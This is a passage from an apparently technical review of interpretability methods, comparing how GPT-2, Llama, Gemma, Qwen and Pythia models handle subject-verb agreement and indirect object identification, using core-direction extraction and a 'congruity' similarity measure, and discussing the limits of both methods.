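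### One direction for singular and plural

Schiffman next studied subject–verb agreement in six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The prompts were phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", where the last noun differs in number from the subject. The output of interest was the score for "are" and "were" minus the score for "is" and "was".

In each model, the core was a single direction in a late layer. The results below use AUC, the probability that a plural prompt scores higher than a singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always ranks the wrong form higher.

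| Intervention | AUC across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the core direction | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove it | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse it | 0.02–0.09 |

Removing the direction makes the models worse than chance, presumably because they then match the verb to the distracting noun. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the reversal throughout a longer text, it caused errors in other verbs too.

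A prompt's position along this direction was similar across models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some similarity is inevitable because all the models distinguish singular from plural, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of both nouns' number.

The six models therefore share a variable, but it is less clear whether they share an algorithm. The direction is in the last eighth of the layers in every model, and the model has probably found the subject by then. Two models could find the subject in different ways and still record whether it is singular or plural along one direction just before choosing the verb.

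### Two linked cores for indirect object identification

IOI is a better test because it takes several steps. Schiffman added the IOI experiments in a November 2026 revision. They use the same six models, and the prompts in each pair differ only in which name occurs twice ("John gave a drink to" or "Mary gave a drink to").

With a core at the last token alone, reversing its 7 to 21 directions almost always switched the model to the wrong name, but removing them left an AUC of 0.80 to 1.00. The "carry" variable that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Llama behaved the same way, and they concluded that the model probably didn't use it. Schiffman suggests instead that the information is spread over several places in the network.

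To test this, Schiffman extracted cores at the second mention of the repeated name and at the last token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.8 percent of the activation space. On new sentences with new names, keeping only these cores preserved an AUC above 0.99, and reversing either one switched the answer. Removing both lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.69. This supports the explanation, although the three largest models kept some ability to find the name without the cores.

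The contents of the first core fit the GPT-2 small circuit. To reverse the answer reliably, Schiffman had to make two changes at the repeated name, one to the difference between the two names and one to a direction that is the same for all pairs of names. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-2 small uses both the repeated name and its place in the sentence.

A matrix A then describes how the two cores are connected:

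change in the last-token core ≈ A × change in the repeated-name core

Schiffman fitted A to runs without interventions. When the repeated-name core was replaced with its value from the other prompt in the pair, A correctly predicted an average of 77 percent of the resulting change at the last token.

Schiffman tested one model's matrix in another by fitting linear maps between the two models' cores on half of the prompt pairs. The maps translate the second model's repeated-name core into the first model's coordinates, where the first model's matrix predicts the change, and then translate the prediction back. On the other half of the pairs, the transferred matrices predicted 60 percent of the change, compared with about 0 percent when the maps were shuffled.

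The 60 percent is an average over 30 transfers, six of which are between GPT-2 models. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, every transferred matrix came from another family, and the average was 58 percent, compared with 81 percent for the models' own matrices. This is strong evidence of a common structure, but the models also differ in ways that linear maps between the cores do not capture.

### How congruity works

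Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can then compare sets of implementations without writing down either description.

The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Any two networks with the same outputs match the trivial description "take the input and return the answer", and Sun and Toneva prove that without some restriction on the level, equivalent descriptions would mean nothing more than identical behaviour. In their method, the level depends on which changes to a network the researcher treats as harmless:

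1. Create variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task. The variants should all run the same algorithm as the original.
2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and record their activations on the same inputs.
3. Measure the distance between two sets of activations by how badly a linear map predicts one from the other. Do this in both directions and use the larger error.
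4. Check whether the first variant of network 1 is closer to its sibling than to the variant of network 2. Repeat this many times and call the share of such cases p₁.
5. Swap the networks' roles to get p₂, then calculate

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer half the time, so both shares are 0.5 and the congruity is 1. If the sibling is always closer, both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0.

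The formula also gives 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which could happen if the variants of network 1 form a tight cluster in the middle of widely scattered variants of network 2. These two sets would be easy to tell apart, so it would be safer to report p₁ and p₂ separately.

Sun and Toneva also prove an upper bound on how different two descriptions can be. In simplified form, it is

difference between descriptions ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

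Here κ is the largest distance between any two implementations of one description. A coarse description such as "remove the name that occurs twice" allows very different implementations, so κ is large and similar activations prove little. The guarantee is more useful for detailed descriptions.

### Six ways to recognize a permutation

To test congruity where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva used a task in which a network has to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. Three of them work like this on shorter lists:

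| Solution | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort from largest to smallest, add 0, 1, 2 in order, and check that all results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Sort from smallest to largest and check that odd and even numbers alternate | Odd, even, odd: yes | Odd, even, even: no |
| Replace each number by how many others are smaller, and check for duplicates | 1, 2, 0: yes | 1, 1, 0: no |

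They compiled each solution into a transformer and trained 100 networks to implement it, using the method behind InterpBench. The networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and activation vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, despite large differences in architecture. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding solutions. The score of 0.43 makes sense because the sorting solutions share a step and then differ. The measure can thus reflect partial similarity between algorithms.

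The test is easier than comparing ordinary networks, though. The training method forces each network to represent the intermediate variables of its assigned program, so two networks with the same program must share information. Networks trained without this constraint may also contain a lot of unrelated information.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then studied IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They created 10 variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with outputs from a sentence in which the names had swapped roles. They compared the activations on 200 sentences.

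Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. However, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, perhaps because of their name mover heads.

The model families are a questionable standard for judging the result. Sun and Toneva assume that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and the Pythia models another. But GPT-2 medium lowers the score of one of the names in a way that is closer to the Pythia models than to GPT-2 small. The score of 0.13 may therefore partly reflect other differences between the families, such as their training data.

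In a third experiment, they used congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and ordinary next-token prediction. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation. This result is plausible because predicting these tokens depends heavily on grammar. But similar activations within one network could also come from information that neither task uses.

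### Why one study finds unity and the other finds division

Schiffman found a common IOI structure across four families of models, while Sun and Toneva found a sharp division between two. The results do not contradict each other directly, because the studies have only the GPT-2 family in common:

| | Core extraction | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | GPT-2, Pythia |
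| Activations compared | 16–143 directions at two tokens | The models' hidden activations |
| Question | How much of a change does another model's matrix predict? | Is another model farther away than a variant of the same model? |
| Result across families | 58% for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, compared with 81% for their own matrices | 0.13 |

The measures could also disagree about the same pair of models. Congruity depends on which of two distances is smaller, however small the gap. If Schiffman's results were scored this way, they would also separate the models, since a model's own matrix made better predictions than the transferred ones in five of the six cases. Two models could be very similar and still have a congruity of 0.13 if they differ consistently, so the figure doesn't mean that they have only 13 percent in common.

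Schiffman also subtracts one prompt's activations from those of a nearly identical prompt. This removes almost everything except the effect of the repeated name, including most of what could distinguish the models. Sun and Toneva compare much more of the activations, so any consistent difference in how two model families represent sentences can lower the score.

This is partly a difference in the level of description. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar with respect to a detailed task, they are also similar with respect to any coarser version of it. The reverse does not hold, so two models can match in which name they avoid, and roughly in how that information moves, while differing in the details.

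The families can look very different at the level of individual heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads until the IOI score gap had fallen by 80 percent. This took one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models, but two to five in Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, though the families also differ in training.

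In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, and removing the heads in that layer also destroyed the models' ability to recall facts. It may therefore do some general processing that many tasks need. Schiffman's Qwen model was larger than any of these, but it had the same two-site structure as the GPT-2 models. The number of heads a task depends on seems a poor guide to whether models share such a structure.

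### Is a shared subspace a shared algorithm?

Both methods rely on linear relationships. If two networks store the same variable in different nonlinear ways, a linear map may fail to match them, making them look more different than they are. Sun and Toneva note that their framework allows other measures of similarity, but more flexible maps bring back the risk of matching almost any two networks.

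*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that in two-layer linear networks, similar representations do not guarantee similar functions, or vice versa. The exception is networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights, which must use task-specific representations. *Representation biases* (2025) describes the same concern in neuroscience, where correlated representations need not mean matching computations.

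Schiffman's interventions are a partial answer, because they show that the cores affect the output. But a core at one site is at most one variable of an algorithm. In IOI, the two cores and the matrix between them describe two variables and their relationship. The matrix summarizes everything between the two sites, including what the S-inhibition heads do, but doesn't show the intermediate steps, so two models could have equivalent matrices and different steps. Congruity covers more of the network, but it is only a number, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this is not enough to recover the algorithm.

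Both methods require some prior knowledge. To use ACE, a researcher has to choose the task, the output to measure and the tokens to examine, and earlier circuit studies had already shown that the two IOI sites were important. To use congruity, a researcher has to identify components that can be changed without affecting the behaviour. This is less demanding than finding a full circuit, but these components may differ between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares Pythia's circuits for two IOI templates and finds them very similar but not identical, possibly because one template contains the word "to" twice.

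A comparison on chosen inputs can also miss a mechanism that those inputs never activate. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparisons on ordinary pictures did not reveal the change. The researchers' own measure, tensor similarity, detected it because it compares the weights directly, without using inputs. The measure requires networks that use multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear functions, so it does not apply to models such as GPT-2.

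Tensor similarity equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. That makes it a stricter test of behaviour than comparing outputs on any sample of inputs, but two whole networks that sort lists by different algorithms would still score 1. To compare their algorithms, a researcher would have to apply the measure to matching parts of the networks, and would first need to know which parts match.

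The GPT-2 models that learned to track shuffled objects would be a harder test for ACE and congruity than IOI. They share an architecture, and about half learned each of the two algorithms, so a method could not group them correctly just by picking up differences between model families. A method that detects algorithms should group the models by the algorithm they learned.
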